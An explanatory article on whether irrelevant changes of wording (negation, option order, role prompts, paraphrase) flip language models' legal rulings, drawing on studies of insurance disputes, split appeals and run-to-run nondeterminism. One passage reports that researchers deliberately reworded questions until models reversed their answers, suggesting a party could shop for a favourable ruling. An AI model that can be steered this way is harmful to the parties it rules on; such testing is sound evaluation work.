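# Can irrelevant wording change an AI system's ruling?

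## What counts as an irrelevant change of wording?

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which people have begun to use for decisions as well as conversation. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) points to research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work, and to a new arbitration service in which an AI system takes the lead and a human reviews its output. Others have proposed using language models for insurance claims and medical triage, and AI developers routinely use them to grade other AI systems.

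A ruling should depend on the facts and the rule. But a language model computes its answer from all the text it receives, including details that should have no bearing on the outcome, such as the order of two options, the choice of phrase, or how polished a lawyer's prose is. Researchers have therefore tested whether changing such details changes the ruling. Every such test requires a prior legal or moral judgement about which details should not matter, and counting the altered words is not enough to make that judgement.

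### The trampoline case

The Weston family hired James Snell, who ran a landscaping business in Fairhope, Alabama, to set a trampoline level with the ground in their yard. Judge Branch (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, recounted that Snell dug and drained a pit, built retaining walls of concrete block, topped them with a decorative wooden cap, then assembled the trampoline and lowered it in. A few years later a girl fell off it. Her father sued the Westons, and later Snell, alleging that she had hit her face on the wood. Snell asked his liability insurer to defend him, but his policy applied only to injuries arising from the operations it listed. The only operation listed was landscaping, which the policy did not define. The insurer refused to defend him.

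The trial judge looked at dictionary definitions and found that the everyday meaning of "landscaping" did not include installing a trampoline. On appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom was less sure and asked ChatGPT the same question.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, turned the dispute into a short test item about a contractor called John, and asked whether his insurance covered him, given how ordinary speakers of English would understand "landscaping". They put the closing question in nine ways. Three of them, slightly abridged, run as follows:

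- Is John covered by the insurance, yes or no?
- Is John not covered by the insurance, yes or no?
- Is John covered by the insurance? (A) Not covered. (B) Covered.

Someone who thinks John is covered answers "yes" to the first question, "no" to the second and "B" to the third. Nothing about John, the trampoline or the policy changes between the questions, so the outcome should not change either. However, the fifteen models in the study almost never gave consistent answers to all nine versions.

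### From text to ruling

A "ruling" here means a choice among a few fixed outcomes, such as covered or not covered, affirm or reverse, or safe or unsafe. The text the model rules on has two parts, the instruction and the case file. Whoever runs the system writes the instruction, which specifies what the model should decide and how it should answer. The parties supply most of the case file, which contains the facts, evidence and arguments.

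Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used a typical setup. Their case file contained the facts of an appeal, a statement of the central legal issue and one argument for each side, in random order. They instructed the model to decide as a court in the relevant country would, and to put only the winning party's name on the last line. The model received the case file and the instructions together, and any word in either could affect the result.

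At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Purushothama and colleagues ended their questions with the cue "Final answer is:", so that the next token would usually be a yes or a no. They then added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for the variants of "no", and compared the totals. Suppose the total is 0.55 for yes and 0.40 for no, with the rest spread over other words. Those totals would be a ruling that John has cover if the model was answering the first version of his question, but that he does not if it was answering the negated version.

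In ordinary use the system must pick one token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero it takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, favoring more probable tokens, so the model in the example would sometimes answer "no". Many current models first write pages of reasoning, one token at a time, and the last line counts as the ruling. Suttle and Lillis noticed that this line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it.

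AI systems can rule differently on identical text even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove chance. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US appeals on which the judges had disagreed and condensed each into five paragraphs, three of facts and one of argument for each side. They submitted the same text for each case twenty times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners across the twenty runs in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. The cause is uncertain because the companies do not disclose how they run their models. One possible cause is rounding. Computers round the numbers they add, the order of addition affects the rounding, and that order can vary with the server and its load.

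Those three were the leading models of 2024 and are now obsolete, but researchers still need to control for the effect, known as run-to-run variation. A flip is a change of ruling between two versions of the same case. If a model sometimes gives different rulings on identical text, some flips will appear after any rewording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore submitted every text three times to much newer models before changing any wording. They subtracted the rate of disagreement between identical runs from the rate of flips, and attributed only the excess to the wording.

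### Irrelevant under which rule?

An immaterial change is a change of text that gives no reason for a different ruling under the rule being applied. The same fact can therefore matter under one rule and not another, as the end of Snell's case shows. The appeals court never decided what "landscaping" means. Snell's insurance application had asked whether he built or put up any recreational or playground equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so that answer decided the case. Newsom thought the Alabama statute did not cover every application, but he accepted the state supreme court's reading. Under a rule that looked only at the policy's own words, Snell's answer would have been irrelevant. Purushothama and colleagues left the application out of their version, which is harmless in a test of ordinary meaning but would remove the deciding fact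 in an Alabama court.

A defendant's remorse often has no bearing on whether he committed the offence, but a court may properly weigh it when sentencing him. Adding a line about remorse to the file can therefore be irrelevant to the verdict but relevant to the punishment. Similarly, *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues changes for testing AI on criminal cases, classes a defendant's unrelated past behaviour as irrelevant and recidivism as relevant. Both are facts about his past, but the law attaches a consequence only to recidivism.

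The size of an edit therefore doesn't show whether it is irrelevant. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that for AI graders, language models that judge the output of other AI systems, changing two words can change the correct verdict even when rewriting a paragraph would not. They also argue that people must decide which edits are irrelevant, because a model that sorted the edits might have the same blind spots as the model being tested.

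The researchers' own experience suggests that people find this difficult too. For a task that involved judging whether a scientific claim overreached its evidence, a language model produced 190 edits that were meant to be harmless. Three human annotators checked them, and only 96 were kept. Nearly all the rejected edits were of two kinds that lengthened a sentence. Some added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something the evidence had not established. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, one of the three annotators kept objecting to edits that only described a thing more precisely. Changes to formatting, tone and word order caused almost no disagreement.

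The definition does not require anyone to know the right ruling. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same case. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the interests differently. Either ruling might be defensible by itself, but nobody could defend giving one to a claimant whose form lists "covered" first and the other to a claimant whose form lists it second.

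### Where the wording can vary

Wording can vary in five places. In each of them a harmless change may sit close to one that ought to count.

| Place | Who usually controls it | Should not matter | Should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Whoever runs the system | "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" |
| The form of the question | Whoever runs the system | "Yes or no" becomes "no or yes" | "Ordinary speakers" becomes "the insurance trade" |
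| The telling of the facts | The parties | A paraphrase, or background with no legal bearing | An intentional act becomes a negligent one |
| The style of the arguments | The parties' advocates | Plain prose becomes emotional prose | An advocate raises a new legal point |
| The order of the material | Whoever assembles the file | The insurer's argument moves ahead of the policyholder's | The events change order, so that the other man struck first |

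The second column separates accidental wording choices from strategic ones. A party to a dispute normally cannot change the instruction, but it can rewrite its own account of the facts as often as it likes and submit the version that works best. An operator may choose one phrasing of the question without much thought and apply it to thousands of claims.

### Borderline cases

Negating the question belongs among the immaterial changes, though a negated question is easier to misread. It asks for the same information as the positive question but swaps "yes" and "no", so a tester has to convert the answers before counting flips. In English, "no" in reply to "Is John not covered?" can mean either that he is covered or that he isn't. Purushothama and colleagues concede that their most complicated version, which asks whether one disagrees that John is not covered, is hard even for people. A model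 that gets it wrong may have misread the question without changing its assessment of the policy. John receives the wrong decision either way, but the operator can fix a misreading by asking the question positively.

A better argument is harder to classify, because judges are supposed to be open to argument. The duty to hear both sides would be pointless if nothing they submitted could affect the ruling. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who says judges should be ready to change position while avoiding both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". Suttle and Lillis distinguish two ways in which one advocate can beat another. One is to raise a point that the other missed, which gives the judge a reason and so counts as a material change. The other is to make the same point more convincingly. If only the prose is better, the change is immaterial,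 and a judge swayed by it is rewarding the advocate's skill rather than the merits of the case. The distinction is not sharp, since clear writing can also help a judge see a reason that was already there. Suttle and Lillis use the term "persuadability" for how far a ruling depends on who argued a side when the merits are held constant.

Some phrases that mean much the same in casual speech differ in law. A rule worded "you should avoid doing this" tolerates exceptions that "you must not do this" does not. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each rewritten rule with the original on six points: its force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default outcome, and how serious a breach has to be. Moving an exception from the middle of a rule to the front passed the check. Rewriting a rule that began from "unsafe" so that it began from "safe" failed, because the new version could favour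 a different outcome when the evidence was thin. Changing a word in the facts can also matter. A witness might say loosely that a man "stole" her savings when he tricked her into handing them over, and that verb bears on whether the charge is theft or fraud.

### Two standards at once

A decision-maker has to meet two standards, which Chen and colleagues express as probabilities: that its verdict stays the same after an edit that changes no material fact, and that its verdict changes after an edit that does. To prove that neither probability constrains the other, they point out that a judge who always rules "covered" scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, while a judge who reverses after every edit scores zero on the first and perfectly on the second.

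The first of these has been observed in real models. Purushothama and colleagues tested fifteen models, and three of them, all small members of Meta's Llama family, gave the same answer to all 138 insurance disputes in the study when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Their answers were steady, but they stayed the same even when the facts of the dispute changed.

Stronger models can fall short of either standard. When Chen and colleagues tested seven AI graders on scientific claims, the graders kept 94.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits but changed only 31.9% when an edit made the claim broader or more confident. In a separate study of criminal law, Chen and colleagues found the opposite weakness in GPT-5.2. It scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its list of applicable statutes when the facts changed materially, but 0.06 for keeping the list the same when the researchers added misleading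 material. The two results are not directly comparable. A list of statutes is a stricter measure than a two-way ruling because it can differ by a single entry, and the added material was meant to mislead, whereas the harmless edits in the first study changed only format, tone and word order.

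## Why could a few words change a machine's ruling?

In the trampoline example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" a probability of 0.40, so it ruled that John had cover. The odds in his favour were about 1.4 to 1, which is close enough that a small shift caused by the wording can reverse them. If the model had given "yes" 0.97 and "no" 0.02, the same shift would have made almost no difference.

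### Margin and shift

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, positive values favour party A, and negative values favour party B. A simple model of a ruling is then:

log-odds of a ruling for A = merits + wording shift

The merits are the AI system's own assessment of the facts and the rule, which may be mistaken. The shift is the amount the wording adds to or subtracts from the merits. At temperature zero, the system rules for A if the sum of the merits and the shift is above zero, and for B if it is below. The margin is the distance of the merits from zero, so a rewording flips the ruling only if its shift is against the side the merits favour and larger than the margin.

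Suppose a rewording takes 0.6 off the log-odds for A:

| Case | Before | After | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.3 (57% for A) | -0.3 (43%) | Flips to B |
| Leaning | 1.0 (73%) | 0.4 (60%) | Stays with A |
| Clear | 4.0 (98%) | 3.4 (97%) | Stays with A |

Small shifts therefore produce sharp changes only where the margin is small. In the close case, a temperature of zero makes A go from winning every time to losing every time. At a temperature of one, A's chance of winning would fall only from 57% to 43%.

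Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*, where the disturbance was the tiny rounding errors that vary from run to run. They ran four open models 50 times on the same questions and recorded the probabilities behind the text. The errors moved the models' raw scores, whose differences are log-odds, by similar amounts at every probability. But the probabilities themselves moved noticeably only between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This supports the arithmetic, though it doesn't show that a given rewording shifts the log-odds equally in every case.

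A small average shift in scores can still move many cases into a different category. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score texts for toxicity, sentiment and political leaning, changing one feature of the rating scale at a time. On a common scale from 0 to 1, scores moved by about 0.10 on average, yet roughly 20% of texts changed category. They give the example of a toxicity score that rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and changes from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", while a rise from 0.70 to 0.95 leaves the category unchanged. Some of the 20% must come from coarse scales, since a three-point scale of whole numbers can't represent a score like 0.36.

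How close a case is depends on both the case and the model, and a case that is close for one model is often clear for another. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme resubmitted 500 split appeals to three models, only 24 produced varying rulings from all three. About 12 would have done so if the models' instability had been unrelated, which suggests that some cases tend to be close for all three models.

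When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its final answer is a poor measure of the margin, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. A better measure is how often complete runs favour each party. If 14 out of 20 runs favour one party, the log-odds are about 0.85.

### Where the shift comes from

A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it may pick up associations between phrases and outcomes. If "frivolous" often precedes a dismissal in the judgments it was trained on, the word might make the model more likely to dismiss a case, whatever the file contains. The best evidence comes from exam questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and 28 of 34 models did worse on the new versions. The effect was weaker on newer tests,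 perhaps because fewer of their questions had appeared in the models' training text. Familiar phrasing probably helps models answer exam questions, but it is still a conjecture that particular legal phrases change rulings in the same way.

**A lean towards "yes" or "no"** is well established in small and older models. Six of the fifteen models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 plain yes-or-no insurance questions. Training a model to follow instructions changed the lean unpredictably. One Llama model went from 80 rulings of "covered" to none, and Google's Gemma went from 39 to 131. By comparison, most human respondents favoured cover in 84 of the disputes.

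A lean towards "yes" can flip a ruling when the wording changes what "yes" means. Suppose the merits favour John by 0.3 in log-odds and the model leans towards "yes" by 0.6. If the question is whether he is covered, the two add up to 0.9 in his favour, which is a 71% probability of a ruling for him. If the question is whether he is *not* covered, the lean counts against him. The total is then -0.3, or 43%, and he loses.

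**Trouble with negation** can produce very similar results. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked whether each model agreed with a proposed decision, worded in four ways. The researchers counted disagreement with "they should not rob the store" as support for the robbery. On average, support for the act was 52 percentage points higher under the most favourable wording than under the least favourable. Gemini 3 Flash's support did not change with the wording, while support from OLMo 3, a small open model, changed by the full 100 points.

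The 52 points overstate the effect of adding "not" alone, because two of the four wordings were conditionals, such as "not [goal] if [action]", which a careful reader might not treat as equivalent. When only "should" changed to "should not", average support rose from 29% to 80% among the small open models and from 25% to 40% among US commercial models, but fell from 31% to 27% among Chinese ones. Opposite changes in individual dilemmas can cancel out in these averages.

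Elkins and Chun conjecture that models react to "rob the store" and overlook the "not". A general tendency to answer "disagree" would also fit the results. The small models disagreed with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time. Negation is known to disturb small models' answers, but the mechanism has not been established.

**Preference for an option's position or label** is well established, but its cause is unknown. Purushothama and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the options changed models' scores on multiple-choice tests. In their own study, the model's answer to a lettered question differed from its usual ruling in 39% of cases when "covered" was listed first, and in 24% when "not covered" was first. The first option was always labeled A, so the comparison can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter.

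The evidence for **agreement with a view that the question suggests** is weaker, and this cause remains a conjecture for rulings. Purushothama and colleagues asked some models whether they agreed with the statement "John is covered by the insurance", and then with its negation. In the larger instruction-trained Llama model, the change moved the rate of "covered" rulings by 46 points, and the model overwhelmingly agreed with the negated statement. This may have been deference to the statement, but a tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same result. Models also don't always defer, since the small models in Elkins and Chun's study disagreed, on average, more often than not with all four wordings of a decision.

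### Why identical text can produce different rulings

A ruling can flip even when the text stays the same. At temperatures above zero, random sampling can change the ruling, and some reasoning models have no temperature setting. At temperature zero, the remaining suspected cause is rounding error. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why rounding errors differ from one run to the next.

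A server handles many users' requests in batches. Batch size varies with traffic, and the software groups its additions differently for different batch sizes. Grouping affects the result because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

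Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and builds on the same fix. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that other serving software has also begun to adopt it.

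*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how small a shift in probability can change a model's next word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, with the same text up to that point, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it chose "have" instead. The log-odds between the two words had moved by only about 0.125.

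Long reasoning gives this more chances to happen. The model computes each token from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens, so one changed word can change the rest of the argument. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models often give their top two candidate tokens nearly equal probabilities. When they varied the hardware and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Calculating with more digits removed that variation. Commercial servers also batch requests and round numbers, so the same causes probably explain why the rulings on the split appeals varied.

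### Do newer models shift less?

Research on this weakness began with the layout of the text. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Passage" and "Answer". Across 53 tasks, a model's accuracy typically differed by 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten layouts. The largest gap was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The problem persisted with larger models, worked examples and instruction training, and a layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another.

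Some of that sensitivity may have come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted a model as correct if it gave the right option the highest probability among the permitted answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of scoring misses correct answers that the model phrases in its own way. When they used an AI grader to judge the meaning of the full answers, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across twelve wordings of one test fell from 28 points to half a point. Accuracy can still hold steady while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. When human annotators checked a sample of answers, only 73% of the questions had the same mark, right or wrong, under all twelve wordings.

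Results from 2026 mostly show that larger models are less sensitive to wording, at least within a family. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell steadily as models got larger within each family. Elkins and Chun found no reliable link with size, but they compared models from different makers, whose training differs in many other ways.

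Reasoning before answering usually makes a model more consistent as well. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Both size and reasoning made answers more consistent across paraphrases, but many answers still flipped. In Elkins and Chun's dilemmas, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 swung by 23 points, compared with 48 for the ordinary version. Reasoning helped other model families less, and in some dilemmas it made the swing larger.

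*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of equivalent logic problems. Allowing the model a little reasoning instead of none raised the consistency of its answers by 16.8 points. On the longest problems, even with high reasoning effort, it solved 94% of the originals but only 65% of the equivalent versions.

Other tests found almost no effect. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered between 98.6% and 98.8% of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three different prompts, so at most 2.8% of its answers can have changed between right and wrong from one prompt to another. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas, such as one in which rain falls on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat, and detected no reliable change in how often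 four models put the living creature first. This result is an average over all the dilemmas, so individual choices could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out.

A newer model could be steadier because wording shifts it less or because it favors one answer by a larger margin. Most of these studies count changed answers, so they cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters for rulings because a more capable model becomes surer of the one right answer to an exam question, but may find an appeal that split three judges just as close as an older model did. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), the nearest test on criminal cases, compared two generations by reversing the order of incriminating and exonerating evidence and asking the models to rate guilt. The order swayed GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in a similar way, but GPT-5.2 less strongly.

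### Do sound reasons guarantee a steady ruling?

Wording may change a model's ruling even when the model gives sound legal reasons for it. In the opposite rulings that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert reviewed, the analysis was sound on both sides. One of their cases depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than the state's interest required. The models found that it did not when they upheld the restriction, and that it did when they struck it down. The standard is vague enough that a competent opinion can follow from either finding.

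Those flips occurred on identical text, but a change of wording could act at the same point. Suppose a model leans by 0.3 towards finding the restriction narrow enough, and reversing the order of the arguments subtracts 0.6. The model would now find the restriction too broad, and its written reasons would discuss that breadth without mentioning the order of the arguments. A human judge's opinion can also leave out what tipped the decision.

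Elkins and Chun's models also gave reasons. The prompt told them to think through the ethical considerations first and explain their decisions, but most models' decisions still varied widely. Nobody checked whether the explanations were sound, so that result is not conclusive on its own. Stated reasons let a reader catch a misread statute or a missing fact. But finding out whether the wording affected the ruling requires changing the wording and submitting the case again.

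## How often does rewording the question change the answer?

When researchers keep the case file fixed and reword only the question or the instruction, the share of rulings that change ranges from under 2% to about half. The rate is low when the model strongly favors one ruling, and high for close cases, small or old models, and questions that people would also find hard to understand on first reading.

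### Flips without any rewording

Some rulings would change even without rewording, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured this variation on their 500 split appeals, but their figures can't be compared directly with the results of a rewording test. They found GPT-4o unstable in 43.0% of cases, counting any case where even one of its twenty runs differed from the rest. A rewording test often compares only two runs, one for each wording, and a disagreement is less likely among two runs than among twenty. If a case split 14 to 6, two runs picked at random would disagree 44% of the time. If it split 19 to 1, they would disagree 10% of the time, and a disproportionate number of GPT-4o's unstable cases split close to 19 to 1. Even if every unstable case had split 10 to 10, two runs would have disagreed in only about 23% of the 500 cases. The same calculation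 gives a maximum of about 6% for Claude 3.5 and 27% for Gemini 1.5.

So if someone gave GPT-4o two wordings of each of these cases, once each, and 15% of the rulings changed, the wording might not be the cause. The same result with Claude 3.5 would be good evidence that it was.

These cases were also designed to be hard. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had OpenAI's o1 condense the court opinions, and told it to present both sides' best arguments with equal strength and not to hint at who had won. GPT-4o then agreed with the real court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. Answers should vary less in routine disputes.

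They also tested o1 as a judge on 50 of the cases, and it was unstable on 14 of them (28%, give or take 12 points). It was probably more stable than GPT-4o at temperature 0, even though OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, which should make it less stable. o1's longer reasoning may be the cause.

### From 20 paraphrases to 2,000

The legal argument about rewording grew out of a proposal to let language models help read contracts. In *Generative Interpretation* (2023), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman tried the idea on real disputes, including one over a fertilizer company's burglary insurance. The insurer refused to pay because the burglars had left tire marks but no visible tool marks, even though the clause requiring tool marks was meant to exclude inside jobs. To check that the answers did not depend on the phrasing, they used 20 machine-written paraphrases.

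Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), repeated the check on a much larger scale. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he took five of Arbel and Hoffman's scenarios, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and recorded the probability a model gave one outcome relative to the other. He found that the results depended considerably on the phrasing, and also on which model he used and how he read off its answer.

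Choi reported how widely the probabilities spread, not how often the ruling changes. A spread from 0.75 to 0.99 in the probability of cover never flips the ruling, while a narrower one from 0.46 to 0.54 can flip it often because it crosses 0.5. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, used Choi's figures to calculate limits on the flip rate for GPT-4.1 in five scenarios. At most 1.8% of rephrasings flipped the ruling in one scenario and at most 3.0% in another. In a third, the rate was between 2% and 9%. The other two were close to a coin toss, with rates between 28% and 52% and between 31% and 47%.

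The average across all five scenarios is between 12% and 23%, though it's possible that no single scenario had that rate. The arithmetic of margins predicts this kind of split between clear and close cases.

The high figures may be too high. Claude 3.5 paraphrased the whole scenario, including the question and the term in dispute, and Purushothama and colleagues note that some of the changes in wording were substantial. A paraphrase that replaced "landscaping" with "garden work" would change the legal question, so a different ruling might be correct. Choi's two ways of measuring a model's confidence also gave different results. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that, in one scenario, at least 28% of rulings flipped according to the method based on token probabilities, but at most 3.5% according to the other.

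Arbel and Hoffman add that Choi gave the models shortened scenarios and did not let them reason, and that all five scenarios came from the most contested questions in appellate litigation. That is a good reason not to apply a rate of 28% or more to routine insurance claims. The rate may be more relevant to courts, because parties tend to settle disputes whose outcome they can predict, which leaves courts with the less predictable ones.

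Arbel and Hoffman's other defence is a comparison with people. In a separate part of his study, Choi asked models and people about ordinary meaning, with questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9, and the third model was 24.1. They conclude that the models vary less than people do, though on these numbers the two look about equal. More importantly, the comparison measures disagreement between respondents, and a judge who disagrees with other judges about tacos may still give the same answer however the question is worded. To find out whether people are as sensitive to rewording as models are, researchers would have to test both wordings on the same people or on comparable groups.

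In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) compare a judge's single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who made up the questions on the spot. Nobody would trust such a survey, however plausible its result, because repeating it would give a different one. Arbel and Hoffman reply that a model's uncertainty can at least be measured, so a court can know when to distrust the model. But a judge who types one question and reads one answer has not measured that uncertainty.

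The two camps are also closer than their papers' titles suggest. Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence about a contract, which the other side can contest. They explicitly do not recommend having models draft decisions, and they say their experiments would not support it.

### Nine forms of one question

Purushothama and colleagues wrote their nine forms of the closing question themselves instead of using machine-written paraphrases. They tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, for 2,070 pairs of model and dispute. The model gave the same ruling under all nine forms in only nine of those pairs. Five of these pairs involved GPT-4, three a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and one a small Mistral model.

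Taken alone, this result exaggerates the problem. A single odd answer out of nine breaks unanimity, and some of the forms were far more likely than others to produce one. The researchers counted how often each form gave a ruling that differed from the majority of the nine. As a share of the 2,070 pairs, their counts come to:

| Form of the question | Differs from the majority |
|---|---|
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
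| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| (A) Covered, (B) Not covered | 39% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| (A) Not covered, (B) Covered | 24% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |

The top four forms account for 67% of all minority rulings. Three of them ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement and contain a negative, either "not" or the "dis-" of "disagree". An insurer or a judge has little reason to ask a question that way. But even with all four removed, the models were unanimous only 33% of the time on the remaining five forms.

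Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" is the rewording that seems least relevant to the ruling. The counts don't show exactly how often it flipped the answer, but they put the rate between 4% and 22% of the pairs. The two forms gave the minority answer 188 and 275 times. The rate is 4% if those occasions overlapped as much as possible and 22% if they never overlapped. The same calculation for adding "not" to the plain question gives a range of 15% to 33%.

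Some of the inconsistency probably comes from models giving a fixed answer whatever the dispute. If a model always answers "yes", or "A" when the options have letters, its answer means John is covered under five of the nine forms and not covered under four, so the test records a 5-4 split on every dispute. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, split 5-4 on 129 of the 138 disputes and answered "yes" to every plain yes-or-no question. The words around the verdict probably didn't change how this model interpreted the policy, because its answers showed little sign that it was interpreting the policy.

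Over all fifteen models, 32% of the rulings were in the minority for their dispute. Tossing a coin for each answer would give about 36%. GPT-4's rate was 18%. It gave the same ruling under at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 disputes, or 49%, and under at least seven forms in 125 of them. The best of the large Llama models gave the same ruling under at least eight forms in two disputes. GPT-4's probabilities changed a lot when the question asked whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered, a wording that is hard even for people. Overall, GPT-4 was fairly steady on straightforward questions but unreliable on convoluted ones.

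The scoring method probably explains little of the inconsistency. Purushothama and colleagues scored token probabilities, which can exaggerate sensitivity to wording, as Hua and colleagues found. Arbel and Hoffman raise the same objection to Choi's work, citing an experiment in which the first token and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time. Purushothama and colleagues anticipated this problem and read all 1,242 responses of one large Llama model by hand. They found only 14 that might not match the scoring, where the model had answered in its own words instead of choosing a lettered option. Requiring an immediate answer may explain more of the inconsistency, since none of the models could reason before ruling.

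The choice of models also limits the result. In the trampoline case, Judge Newsom had argued that language models are useful guides to ordinary meaning because they learn from an enormous range of writing. To test that argument, the researchers chose models that had learned from a great deal of text but had received little further training. GPT-4 was the main exception. The study is therefore good evidence against Newsom's reason for trusting the models, but weaker evidence about the products a judge would use today.

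The researchers also had about 30 human answers to each dispute, which help show whether a model misread the question or changed its assessment of the claim. With the plain yes-or-no question, the large instruction-trained Llama model tended to favour cover where people did, and its probabilities accounted for about half of the variation in the human answers. When the researchers asked whether it disagreed that John was not covered, its answers favoured cover less in the disputes where people favoured it more. That is what one would expect if the model was still following the facts but answering the opposite question.

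GPT-4 matched people best on the plain question too, but it could still disagree with them when it favoured one answer by a wide margin. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 favoured cover by a margin of 0.85 in probability, while only 17% of the human respondents thought she was covered.

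These experiments estimate how often an ordinary change of form flips a ruling, but not how easily a determined person could find a change that does. Purushothama and colleagues report that Waldon and colleagues took Newsom's questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" and deliberately edited them until the models gave the opposite answer. Two successes from two attempts don't measure typical rates, but they make it plausible that a party could keep rewording a question until it got the ruling it wanted.

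### Telling the model what role to play

Operators often begin an instruction by giving the model a role, such as "act as an attorney". In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) tested how this affects a model's answer about efficient breach, which means breaking a contract because paying damages would cost less than performing it. Legal theorists have disagreed for more than a century about whether a party should do this. Some see a contract as a promise that one ought to keep, while others see it as a choice between performing and paying.

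Across 158,388 decisions, the advice of five leading AI systems differed widely. When given no role, one system recommended breach in 3.9% of cases and another in 100%, on identical facts. Telling the systems to act as an attorney made some model families recommend breach more often and others less often.

It is debatable whether this change is immaterial. A lawyer advising a client may properly put more weight on cost than a neutral adviser would, so some of the shift could be legitimate. But if the role had a definite legal meaning, it should shift all the models in the same direction, and it doesn't. An operator who adds the phrase to make the advice more professional therefore can't know in advance which party it will help. A general rule can't correct for the shift either, because it would make the shift larger in some models.

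The choice of system also affected the answer far more than most changes in wording did. A system that recommends breach every time is far from switching sides in any of these cases, so rephrasing the question might never change its recommendation. A company that replaced one of the five systems with another could get the opposite advice in nearly every case, even if it asked the same questions.

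### Would a classifier do better?

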